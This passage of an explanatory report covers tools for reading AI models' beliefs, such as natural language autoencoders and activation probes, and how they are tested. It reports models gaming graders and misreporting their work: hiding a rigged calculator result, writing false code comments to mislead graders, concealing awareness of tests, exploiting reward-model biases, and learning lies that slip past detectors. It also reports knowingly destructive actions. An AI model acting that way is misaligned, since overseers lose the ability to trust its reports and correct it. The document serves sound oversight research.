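Here *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is the rebuilt one and *h̄* is the average of all activations. A reconstructor that always gave the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the activations differ from their average by a squared distance of 0.5, and the rebuilt ones differ from the originals by 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.7.

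The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to turn explanations into activations. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning to write those explanations, and its reward is higher when the reconstructor's output is closer to the original activation. For the publicly released versions, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation, and training favors the ones that earn the highest rewards.

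A fresh copy of a language model produces nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it was never trained on such input. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and list what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of each one. They first trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. This training alone recovered a share of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

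The reward depends only on reconstruction, not on whether the explanation is true or readable, so the text could end up containing a code. Similar proposals in ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge had the same problem. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their scores improved.

To look for a code in the finished NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The share it recovered fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the writing quality declined steadily during training, and the researchers think enough further training would probably produce a code.

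A share of 0.7 means that the reconstructor recovered 70% of the variance in the activations from the explanation. The explanation may not contain 70% of the model's beliefs, because activations also carry grammar, style and topic, which may account for most of the variance. A belief that matters a great deal to an overseer could account for very little of it, so leaving that belief out of the explanation would barely lower the share.

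Explanations also contain false claims at a substantial rate, such as quotations that aren't in the source text. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens and confirm them in other ways. Claims about a model's thoughts are harder to check than quotations, and *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not label even implausible ones false, because nobody knows the true explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) offers public access to NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, so researchers outside Anthropic can also examine these errors.

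### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case it replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian before the vodka came up, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The model seemed fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

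In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. A separate method, which traces how features affect an output, supported this. Deception appeared in the explanations only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers think it noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

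The audit also found signs that the model suspected it was being tested and didn't say so. A model that behaves well in a test it has recognized may behave differently in real use. In one simulation, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was going to replace it and that he was having an affair, so it could have blackmailed him. It didn't, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But an NLA explanation read, "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

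To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took explanations for 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses. They counted a response as showing awareness of a test if a grader found a clear reference to one in any of the 50 explanations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this happened in 16% of tests of whether the model would take destructive actions while programming, although the model never voiced a suspicion in those tests. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and less than 1% for real conversations on claude.ai. Of 16 sets of tests, ten had signs of awareness in more than 5% of responses, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned it.

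### How the researchers checked these beliefs

Nobody can directly check whether the model believed it was in a test, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect that belief and looked at whether the readout changed too.

They first compared tests with real use, as in the figures above. In a sample of 50 programming sessions inside Anthropic, the readout flagged only two, both conversations about designing tests.

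They then pushed the model's activations toward or away from a pattern associated with being tested. The readout rose and fell accordingly on all six sets of tests they tried.

This is weak evidence because the NLA read the same activations that the researchers had just altered. It could have detected the added pattern whether or not the model treated it as a belief.

The most informative check made the test prompts more realistic instead of changing the activations. One multiple-choice chemistry question became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Awareness was the same or lower after the rewriting on all eleven sets of tests, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Realistic prompts also look less like exams, so awareness might have fallen only because the verbalizer had less exam formatting to describe. The researchers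 designed their grader to ignore descriptions of format, and it agreed with their own judgments on 97% of 186 explanations.

The percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they aren't probabilities, so 26% doesn't mean that the model was 26% sure. Checking more tokens would probably raise the figure. In the blackmail test, awareness appeared less often in the readout than in the model's own text. The 50 tokens usually didn't include the short passage where the model voiced its suspicion, and the suspicion didn't appear even in the explanations of neighboring tokens.

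If the researchers had asked the model afterward whether it had been in a test, the model might have lied or worked out an answer only when asked. An NLA takes one activation at a time as input, so it has less opportunity to draw new conclusions from the whole conversation.

To find out whether a model uses a belief, researchers have to change that belief. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the NLA's explanation so that it described a penalty for even numbers, then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. They added the difference to the model's activations at a single token. The model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change to its activations, so the explanation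 had captured something that affected its choice. But the behavior was fragile and didn't appear when the researchers used the public version of the model.

### Auditing agents with and without the tool

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help an AI agent investigate another model. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents, from which it learned that the reward models used in training share 52 strange preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to exploit most of these preferences and hide that it was doing so. The auditing agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it discovered that the target was behaving strangely to exploit the reward models' preferences.

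Anthropic reports that, without access to the target's training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15% of the time and agents without one less than 3%. The agents without an NLA did this poorly even with other tools for reading activations, such as sparse autoencoders. In a typical success, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and then found explanations that described this as a known bias of reward models.

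Agents that could search the documents from the target's early training often found the invented study almost immediately, and an NLA gave them no further advantage. NLAs also didn't help agents find significantly more of the odd behaviors. The choice of layer mattered too. The output of an NLA for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

The test is harder to interpret as mind reading because the verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so its parameters already contained the secret. Some of its explanations may have drawn on that knowledge instead of the activation. Either source is useful to an auditor who wants to uncover a hidden motive, but an overseer who wants to know what the target believed at a particular moment needs the information to come from the activation.

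### Later audits

NLAs produced similar evidence about Claude Mythos Preview. In one training task, the model had to avoid macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The explanations described this line as a way to mislead the grader, although the model's written text contained no such reasoning.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports significant rates of awareness of being tested or graded, which the model doesn't always put into words. Awareness of being graded increased during training and was lower in real use. Suppressing it in Mythos 5 changed how the model communicated in programming tasks, which is evidence that the model used this information.

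The same analyses indicate that when Mythos 5 takes reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task, it is aware that it should not be taking them. This fits UK AISI's later finding that the model often attacked even when it judged the attack harmful.

Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 says it may be in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. But other developments make written reasoning less dependable. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 ranked Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models the company had tested at controlling what they write while reasoning. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, and it continues to analyze the model's internals.

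### Choosing a reader

An NLA generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it explains, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, or to monitor a whole training run. A probe could do both, but only for a question that someone has already thought to ask. An overseer could use an NLA on a few suspicious transcripts to find out what to look for, and then train a probe to detect it in long transcripts and throughout training.

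| Reader | Question it answers | Labels needed | Cost | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe trained on facts | One question, fixed in advance | Examples with known answers | Very low once the labels exist | A probability or score |
| Linear probe trained on posteriors | How likely each hidden state is | The correct posterior for each example | Very low, but few tasks have known posteriors | A probability for each state |
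| Activation oracle | Any question in ordinary language | Questions with known answers, plus unlabelled text | 10 to 90 GPU hours to train in the first experiments, then one written answer per question | A short answer |
| Natural language autoencoder | No question; it describes the activation | No labels for beliefs, but model-written summaries for the warm start | About 580 GPU hours of reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter model, then about 500 tokens per activation | A few short paragraphs |

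## Testing a readout before relying on it

A readout can do well on its test questions and still be wrong about what an agent believes. Before relying on one, an overseer should test it against Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards, each of which is a matter of degree. The overseer should compare the readout's answers with facts that the agent almost certainly knows (accuracy), check that the answers fit together (coherence), and try subjects outside the readout's training data (uniformity), then alter the supposed belief inside the network to see whether the agent's behavior changes to match (use). A readout that does well on all four may still raise too many false alarms to be useful, so the overseer also has to measure its errors in the conditions where it will run.

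### Accuracy, coherence and uniformity

Testing a readout's accuracy requires questions that people can answer and that the agent should be able to answer too. This excludes many of the questions an overseer cares about most. Herrmann and Levinstein give "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" as an example of a claim too contested for a test set. The readout therefore has to be tested on settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth.

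Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, using sentences like "Paris is the capital of France". The probes were very accurate, but the data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, which is about chance. Training the probes on some other negated sentences didn't fix this. Other confusions are harder to remove from a test than this one, since negations are easy to add. For example, on almost any list of settled facts, "true" and "true and believed by most Westerners" apply to the same sentences.

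An overseer can test whether a readout is coherent even when nobody knows the right answer. If the readout gives "the cup is to the right of the dog" a probability of 0.9, it should give about the same probability to "the dog is to the left of the cup" and about 0.1 to the negation. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Burns and colleagues built a probe by searching for this kind of consistency, but it also became unreliable when Herrmann and Levinstein added negations. A readout that tracks what most people think, like the human simulator in the diamond vault, could also pass a consistency test.

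An overseer can test uniformity by fitting the readout on statements about cities and trying it on statements about numbers. The readout should work without adjustment, because the overseer will eventually use it on subjects where no one can supply labels. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in a network's activations that separates true from false can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against a single representation of truth. A model might track truth differently for different subjects. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but an overseer could learn little about its beliefs on one subject from a probe fitted on another.

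### Whether the agent uses what the readout finds

A readout can pass all of these tests by finding information that the network encodes but doesn't use in its choices. The overseer can detect this by changing the activations to represent a different belief, leaving the rest of the situation alone, and checking whether the behavior changes to match. For example, shifting the robot's activations from "locked" to "unlocked" should make it stop calling the locksmith and try the handle.

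*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5 as its example of a good test. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found an internal feature for Texas that became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed this feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had misidentified the feature, the model would probably have answered something else.

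Beliefs are harder to test than this, because their effect depends on what the agent is trying to do. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker, but the two say different things. A simple test is to ask a model whether a sentence is true while flipping its supposed representation of truth. If the answers get worse, the model was probably using that representation, although the change might only have made it more inclined to write the word "false". A less direct question avoids this problem. In Herrmann and Levinstein's hypothetical example, a model must choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to take out in the rain. If an intervention makes the network represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, the model should choose the newspaper.

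The overseer also needs to compare the intervention with a random change of the same size. When Okcu and colleagues did this with their maze agent, the intervention worked no better than the random change. That result could mean that the agent doesn't use the information or that the researchers edited it badly.

A successful edit is also ambiguous. In the experiment where Claude Opus 4.6 chose between odd and even numbers, editing a description of the reward changed the model's choices. Šekrst and Geld note that the edited state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward certain outputs, and the edit would have the same effect in all three cases. Testing how the edit affects several decisions helps distinguish them. If one edit changes whether the robot calls a locksmith, which route it plans and what it tells a visitor about the door, a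 belief explains the results better than a tendency to call locksmiths.

### What a good reconstruction leaves open

The natural language autoencoder (NLA) has a built-in test, the reconstruction score. In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued that this score compares lists of numbers and doesn't measure whether the NLA's description is true.

Šekrst and Geld imagine an explanation with two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the two quoted words. If so, deleting the claim about bad news, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score. They say that the quoted words identify the activation, while the claim about bad news characterizes it. An overseer mostly wants to know whether the characterization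 is right.

In an earlier, related test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who invented the method, removed single claims about the source text from explanations. Reconstruction worsened more when the removed claim was true than when it was false. Among false claims, it worsened more when the claim was close to the actual topic. Both trends were noisy, and the rate of invented details did not fall during training. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score rewards closeness to the right activation, and rewards truth only to the extent that true claims tend to be closer. No one has run the same test on claims about the model's reasoning.

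*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves the objection that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a person will understand the descriptions correctly. Emergent communication is the study of how AI systems that train together develop their own ways of signaling. If the verbalizer swapped "locked" and "unlocked" everywhere and the reconstructor swapped them back, the score would stay the same, but every description of a door would mislead a human reader, as with the robot that swapped the two words in its written beliefs. Any other consistent swap of words would have the same effect.

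The proof doesn't show that training ever produces such an NLA, but an experiment suggests that training does little to prevent false descriptions. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers trained the verbalizer on implausible examples before reinforcement learning. Although 99.3% of the finished NLA's statements were implausible, it recovered 68% of the variance in the activations, compared with 70% for an ordinary NLA. The ordinary NLA was a weak standard for comparison, since reinforcement learning had reduced its share of plausible statements from 21% to 7.6%. A language model judged plausibility, so the plausibility percentages depend on how strict it was. The model under study, Qwen2.5-7B, was also fairly small.

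NLA explanations can be wrong, so Anthropic tries to corroborate its findings by other methods. Šekrst and Geld accept that the original paper does this in its case studies, but they object that corroboration is hardest to get for hidden goals and strategic deception, which the tool is meant to find. Researchers can plant a hidden goal in a test model and check whether the NLA finds it, but for a model in ordinary use, nobody knows the right answer in advance.

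Interventions don't require known correct answers, though, and Šekrst and Geld propose one that takes little compute and works like the odd-and-even experiment. If editing the doubtful claim doesn't change the rebuilt activation, the score doesn't support the claim, and the overseer should mark it as unverified. If the activation does change, the overseer can apply the difference to the model and see whether its behavior changes as the claim implies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already done this with a rhyming couplet. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation of what the model was planning, and the model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

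### What a reader can learn from the explanations

An unreliable description may still be informative. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, published in November, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether NLAs can recover things that a model has picked up but does not report correctly when asked. They used 901 blog posts by authors in three age groups, 996 passages from books written between 1700 and 1920, and 849 English essays by writers with nine native languages. They removed any document that gave the answer away. Mossing also worked on the original NLA method.

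They then asked Qwen3-8B for the author's age group, the historical period or the native language, phrasing each question in 32 ways. They gave Qwen either the document or only NLA descriptions of its own activations at four to eight places in the document. With almost every phrasing, Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions. The activations therefore contained information that Qwen failed to report when it read the text directly.

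This result supports using NLAs to find encoded information, but it doesn't show that Qwen uses that information in its decisions. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the documents alone, so an overseer with access to it would not have needed the NLA for these questions.

Denamganaï tested whether explanations preserve finer details. A language model wrote short true accounts of what was said in about 95 conversations with each of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. It also wrote up to eight false versions of each account that changed one or two claims, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". Another language model read the NLA's explanation of one activation near the end of the conversation and tried to pick the true account.

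False versions can have telltale wording, so Denamganaï also measured how well the reader did with an explanation from the wrong conversation. For Qwen, the reader scored 0.615 with the right explanation and 0.563 with the wrong one, where guessing scores 0.5. The right explanation closed only a small part of the gap to a perfect score:

(0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563) ≈ 12%

For Gemma the figure was about 25%. A reader given the conversation itself closed over 99% of the gap. The explanations were much better at identifying which conversation an activation came from, scoring 0.857 for Qwen. They seem to convey a text's general character, which would also explain why they revealed an author's age or native language, but they lose many of its specific claims.

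This loss could have occurred because the verbalizer and the reconstructor had come to use words in a way only they shared. To test this, Denamganaï used the reconstructors to compare explanations with the true accounts. On Qwen's explanations, the reconstructor from Gemma's NLA did no worse than Qwen's own, even though it had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer. On Gemma's explanations, Gemma's own reconstructor had an advantage of 12 percentage points, but the advantage reversed when the true accounts were worded differently. Gemma's pair may have developed some private usage, but both NLAs lost the details, so private usage can't be the main reason.

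An overseer could answer all of these questions by reading the conversation. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which the conversation doesn't show. In half of the cases the hint had changed the answer, and in the others it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The prompts and answers look alike in both kinds of case. A linear probe on the activations partly distinguished them, scoring 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of questions for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. None of the roughly 1,100 NLA explanations mentioned a hint, and readers of the explanations closed at most 8% of the gap to a perfect score.

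Those explanations all came from the position just before the answer, and the NLA might have mentioned the hint at another position. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B, and their scores stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps. They suggest this may be because activations contain little about what a model would have done under other circumstances. Denamganaï's probes suggest instead, at least for the models they read, that the activations contained the information and the NLA left it out.

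More training doesn't necessarily help. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, after training step 100 the NLAs got worse at revealing a book's period and the steps of a mathematical calculation, even as reconstruction kept improving. Claims about the text became more accurate when another language model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones for 50 extra steps at the end of training, but the explanations became vague when it did so throughout. For example, one source text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola, while the one rewarded and penalized throughout training gave only a "likely university setting".

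An overseer who wants to catch dishonesty may care most about a test in which Qwen had to look something up with a broken tool. Bazzani and Mossing kept the cases where it made up a result and didn't admit it. The explanations sometimes used phrases like "mock license records", which suggest that Qwen was representing the result as invented. Such signs appeared about 1% of the time in honest transcripts. Whether that rate is low enough depends on how rare the dishonesty is.

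### How often an alarm is right

Suppose an agent holds some dangerous belief in one episode out of 1,000, such as the belief that no one is checking its work. A detector catches 95% of these episodes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In 100,000 episodes, 100 contain the belief and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms in the remaining 99,900. The share of alarms that are right is

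95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 9%.

Catching the last five cases would barely change this figure, but reducing false alarms to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. The overseer needs a lot of data to show that the rate is that low, because a detector with no false alarms in 3,000 clean episodes could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

A second detector with the same error rates would also help if its mistakes were independent. About 90 real cases and 10 false ones would then set off both detectors, so 90% of their joint alarms would be right. But two probes trained on the same examples may make the same mistakes, such as flagging an exam-like prompt when the agent doesn't believe it is being tested.

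Whether 9% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person reads the transcript, they will read about 11 or 12 for each real case, which may be worthwhile. If the alarm shuts down a hospital's scheduling agent, the hospital will have more than ten unnecessary shutdowns for every justified one.

Many readouts give a probability instead of an alarm, and that probability can also mislead when the belief is rare. A readout is calibrated if, for example, the things it assigns a probability of 0.9 are true 90% of the time. Suppose a probe is calibrated on a training set in which half of the examples contain the belief. Because the odds there start even, an output of 0.9 means the evidence favors the belief by nine to one. If only one in 1,000 cases in deployment contains the belief, the same evidence raises the odds from 1 to 999 to only 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%.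 To correct for this, the overseer needs to know how common the belief is in deployment, and often doesn't.

Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that a calibration test also include claims that the model couldn't possibly know. A readout that reports 0.95 for "there are an even number of stars in the Milky Way" is measuring something other than a reasonable belief.

Scores like Denamganaï's don't settle these questions, because they compare accounts within one conversation. A detector in use needs one threshold for all conversations. If its numbers are higher in long conversations, it can rank the accounts correctly within each conversation and still raise alarms mostly because a conversation is long.

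### Probes in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that the findings informed the probes now running in Gemini. A probe for beliefs would read activations in the same way and would also be looking for something rare. When choosing a threshold, the researchers counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

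Their main difficulty was a shift between training and use. They trained most of the probes on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much, but real users also submit whole collections of code. Their long test prompts of ordinary traffic averaged over 900,000 tokens. These are the error rates of three probes and of a language model that reads the prompt:

| Detector | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
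|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Probe chosen by the researchers | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens works on short prompts, but in a long prompt, hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code can dilute the score of a one-line request for an attack. Using the highest moving average finds that line, but a long prompt also has many more harmless passages that could score high. The researchers chose a probe that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. Testing the simple linear probe only on short prompts would not have shown an overseer that it misses nearly every attack in long ones.

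Even with the chosen probe, only about 12% of alarms would be correct if attacks were as rare as one short prompt in 1,000. The probe also missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of a conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story.

Kramár and colleagues got their best results by combining the two kinds of detector. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination cost far less than running Flash on everything and made fewer errors than either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide.

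An overseer could use the same arrangement for beliefs, with a low-compute probe on every episode and a slower check on the uncertain ones. The slower check would have to be different. Security experts can recognize an attack by reading the prompt, so they can label examples for the probe, and a language model can recheck the uncertain cases. But a belief may not show in the transcript, so to check one that the probe has flagged, the overseer may have to rerun the episode with the relevant fact changed, or with the belief itself altered in the activations, and see whether the agent acts differently.

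## Using a belief readout as a training signal

Developers could use a readout that passes these tests for training as well as for raising alarms. The agent would lose reward when the readout's score indicates that it is saying something it doesn't believe. This would apply the belief-based rewards of Everitt and colleagues to ordinary neural networks, using a probe or a similar tool to read the agent's beliefs.

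Suppose a probe reads whether a robot believes a door is locked, and training penalizes the robot when its report disagrees with the probe. The penalty may fall because the robot starts to report what it believes. It may also fall because the probe's readings become wrong and agree with the robot's reports, which are still false. The developer sees the same falling penalty either way, and in the second case can no longer use the probe to detect the false reports.

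Four studies from 2025 and 2026 tried versions of this with language models. Their readouts detected invented facts, lies, harmful answers and toxic comments, which are properties of what a model writes. None of the readouts measured a belief about something the overseer couldn't check, so the studies test the training method more than the use of beliefs as rewards.

### Turning a probe score into a penalty

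The most direct method is the one in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). A linear probe's score, *z*, is positive when the probe detects the unwanted property. Each token the model writes then costs

max(0, 1 + z)

A score of 2 gives a loss of 3, a score of 0 gives a loss of 1, and scores of −1 and −5 both give a loss of 0. Training therefore stops lowering the score once it reaches −1. The training algorithm calculates how each parameter affects the score *z* and changes the parameters to reduce the average loss.

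A model could lower this cost by forgetting how to write, so the researchers added a second term:

loss = average penalty + β × drift

Drift measures how much the new model's next-token probabilities differ from the original model's when they answer ordinary requests, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The honesty experiment used β = 16, so a change that cuts the average penalty from 1.2 to 0.2 is worth making if it causes a drift of 0.05 (0.2 + 16 × 0.05 = 1.0), but not if it causes a drift of 0.1 (0.2 + 16 × 0.1 = 1.8).

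In some runs, the researchers used 16 probes at once and added up their penalties, so the model had to satisfy all of them.

### Fixed and refitted probes

Training changes a network's activations, so a probe fitted to the original network may not suit the new one. The researchers therefore compared fixed probes with probes that they updated after every training step. To update a probe, they ran the current model on the original labelled examples and adjusted the probe to the new activations, which required no new labels. In a third version, they fitted a new probe from scratch after each step.

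They made this comparison only for harmful answers. They started from Mistral 7B, whose developers had given it no moderation mechanism, and a copy of Llama 3 8B with its tendency to refuse removed. After up to 50 training steps, they gave the models 40 harmful requests, and another language model rated how harmful the answers were from 0 to 1:

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
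| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One probe, fixed | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| One probe, refitted from scratch | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 16 probes, fixed | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 16 probes, updated | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 16 probes, refitted from scratch | 0.05 | 0.22 |

With fixed probes, the penalty fell to zero while most of the harmfulness remained. Both ways of refitting worked much better. By the end of training, the single probe's direction was as much as 90 degrees from where it began, so the original probe would have been of little use.

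The models that scored lowest on harmfulness still often gave poor answers. They almost never refused outright. When asked how to make a bomb, one gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Many other answers, especially Mistral's, were broken or repetitive text. The penalty specifies only what the model should avoid, not what a good answer would be.

The improvement was also easy to undo. The researchers trained one of the Llama models further on 400 harmless conversations, and its harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83. After the same training, the standard version of Llama, which had ordinary safety training, scored 0.12.

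### Honesty under pressure

To improve honesty, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B against probes fitted to examples of a model that was told to lie. They used only updated probes, so the experiment can't show whether fixed probes would have failed.

They measured the result with MASK, a benchmark that tests honesty separately from accuracy. MASK first uses a plain question to establish what a model says it believes, for example about whether Tyrannosaurus rex existed. A second prompt then pressures the model to say something else, as when a user demands a forceful article proving that the animal was a hoax. The honesty score is the share of cases in which the answer under pressure doesn't contradict the stated belief, even if that belief is false.

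Training with one linear probe raised the score from 0.47 to 0.63. With 16 non-linear probes it reached 0.70, and with 16 linear ones 0.75. The model's general abilities stayed about the same, and its answers remained coherent. In one test, the model played a public relations assistant for the Church of Scientology and had to answer yes or no to whether the Church had targeted critics. The original model answered no, contradicting what it had said when asked plainly, while the model trained with one linear probe answered yes.

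These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers tested the model on the same 100 MASK questions throughout training and reported the highest-scoring step at which the model kept at least 95% of its general ability. With 100 questions, a score near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.05. Chance and selection could therefore explain part of the smallest gain and the ranking of the three probe types, but they are unlikely to explain a rise to 0.75.

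MASK also compares one statement with another. It can't detect a model that gives the same false answer in both situations, because it has no access to what the model encodes. To detect such a model, an overseer needs a belief readout that still works after training.

To find out whether one did, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the trained models and calculated their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if two dishonest answers score 3 and 1 and two honest ones score 2 and 0, the dishonest answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

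The new probes reached 0.98 to 0.99 on the kind of instructed lies they were trained on, about the same as the 0.99 for a probe on the original model. They reached only 0.69 to 0.72 on the answers to MASK, compared with 0.73 before training. Training against probes therefore did little damage to the readout, but the readout did not work well on the kind of dishonesty MASK measures even before this training.

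AUROC also doesn't tell an overseer what score should trigger an alarm. If training lowers every score by 5, the answers keep the same ranking and the AUROC doesn't change, but an alarm set at the old threshold may never go off.

### Reading a frozen copy of the model

A reward can also come from a network that training doesn't change. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features as Rewards* to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models invent. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT with a reward based on activations from a frozen copy of the original model.

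Their system works in four steps:

- One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and a second estimates whether each claim is false.
- When the second probe raises an alarm, software asks the model, in a separate context, to keep the claim, retract it or correct it.
- The frozen copy processes the model's response, and another probe reads the copy's activations to estimate whether the retraction or correction solved the problem.
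- That estimate becomes part of the model's reward, multiplied by scores for being readable and on topic.

Because the scores are multiplied, a convincing correction gets a low reward if it is hard to read. For example, a probe score of 0.9 and a readability score of 0.2 give a reward of at most 0.18.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but most of this came from running probes while the model answered questions. Inserting corrections into an answer as the model wrote it contributed 35 percentage points, because the model then made fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. The corrections themselves contributed another 13 points. The remaining 10 came from the trained model hallucinating less on its own. The 58% reduction also relied on generating 32 candidate responses to each suspect claim and using the reward probes to choose among them.

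The 10-point change is the best measure of how training affected the model's ordinary answers. The model made almost as many checkable claims per answer after training (63.4) as before (63.6), so the change didn't come from saying less. Training also made the model's corrections more successful.

Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards with probes for the first 300 training steps. They estimate that using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search as the judge would have cost about $344,000. They still needed Gemini to label the probes' training examples, so the probes estimate what Gemini would conclude, which may not match what the model believes.

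Freezing the copy prevents training from directly changing the activations that the probes read, which removes one way the reward could become misleading. The model can affect the reading only through the text it writes. After training, the reward probes were equally good for choosing corrections when run on the trained model instead of the copy, so training had not made them less useful for that purpose.

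The disadvantage is that the copy's reading may differ from the belief of the model that wrote the text. For example, if a robot learns during training that a door sticks when unlocked, a copy from before training won't have that knowledge, so a probe on the copy can't check whether the robot is reporting it honestly. The model may also learn to write text that gets a good reading without being correct. Prasad and colleagues found that improving the corrections was easier for their model than evading the probe, but say that further training might change this.

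### How good a lie detector has to be

Freezing the network that the detector reads doesn't guarantee honesty. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a probe on the original model's activations to help label training data, and some of the resulting models lied in most of their answers.

The researchers built a set of about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. They assumed that ordinary labelers prefer a lie they don't notice, while expert labelers prefer the truth but cost too much to check every reply. The detector's output determines which replies an expert sees. A truthful reply earns 1 point, a lie the detector catches loses 1, and a lie it misses earns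 2.

If the detector catches a share *t* of lies and the model can't predict which ones, a lie earns on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is less than the 1 point for telling the truth whenever *t* is above one third, so a detector that catches half of all lies should be good enough, but it wasn't in the experiments with Llama 3.1 8B. When the detector caught less than roughly 70 to 75% of lies, models trained with one algorithm, GRPO, learned to tell lies that it missed and lied more than 85% of the time.

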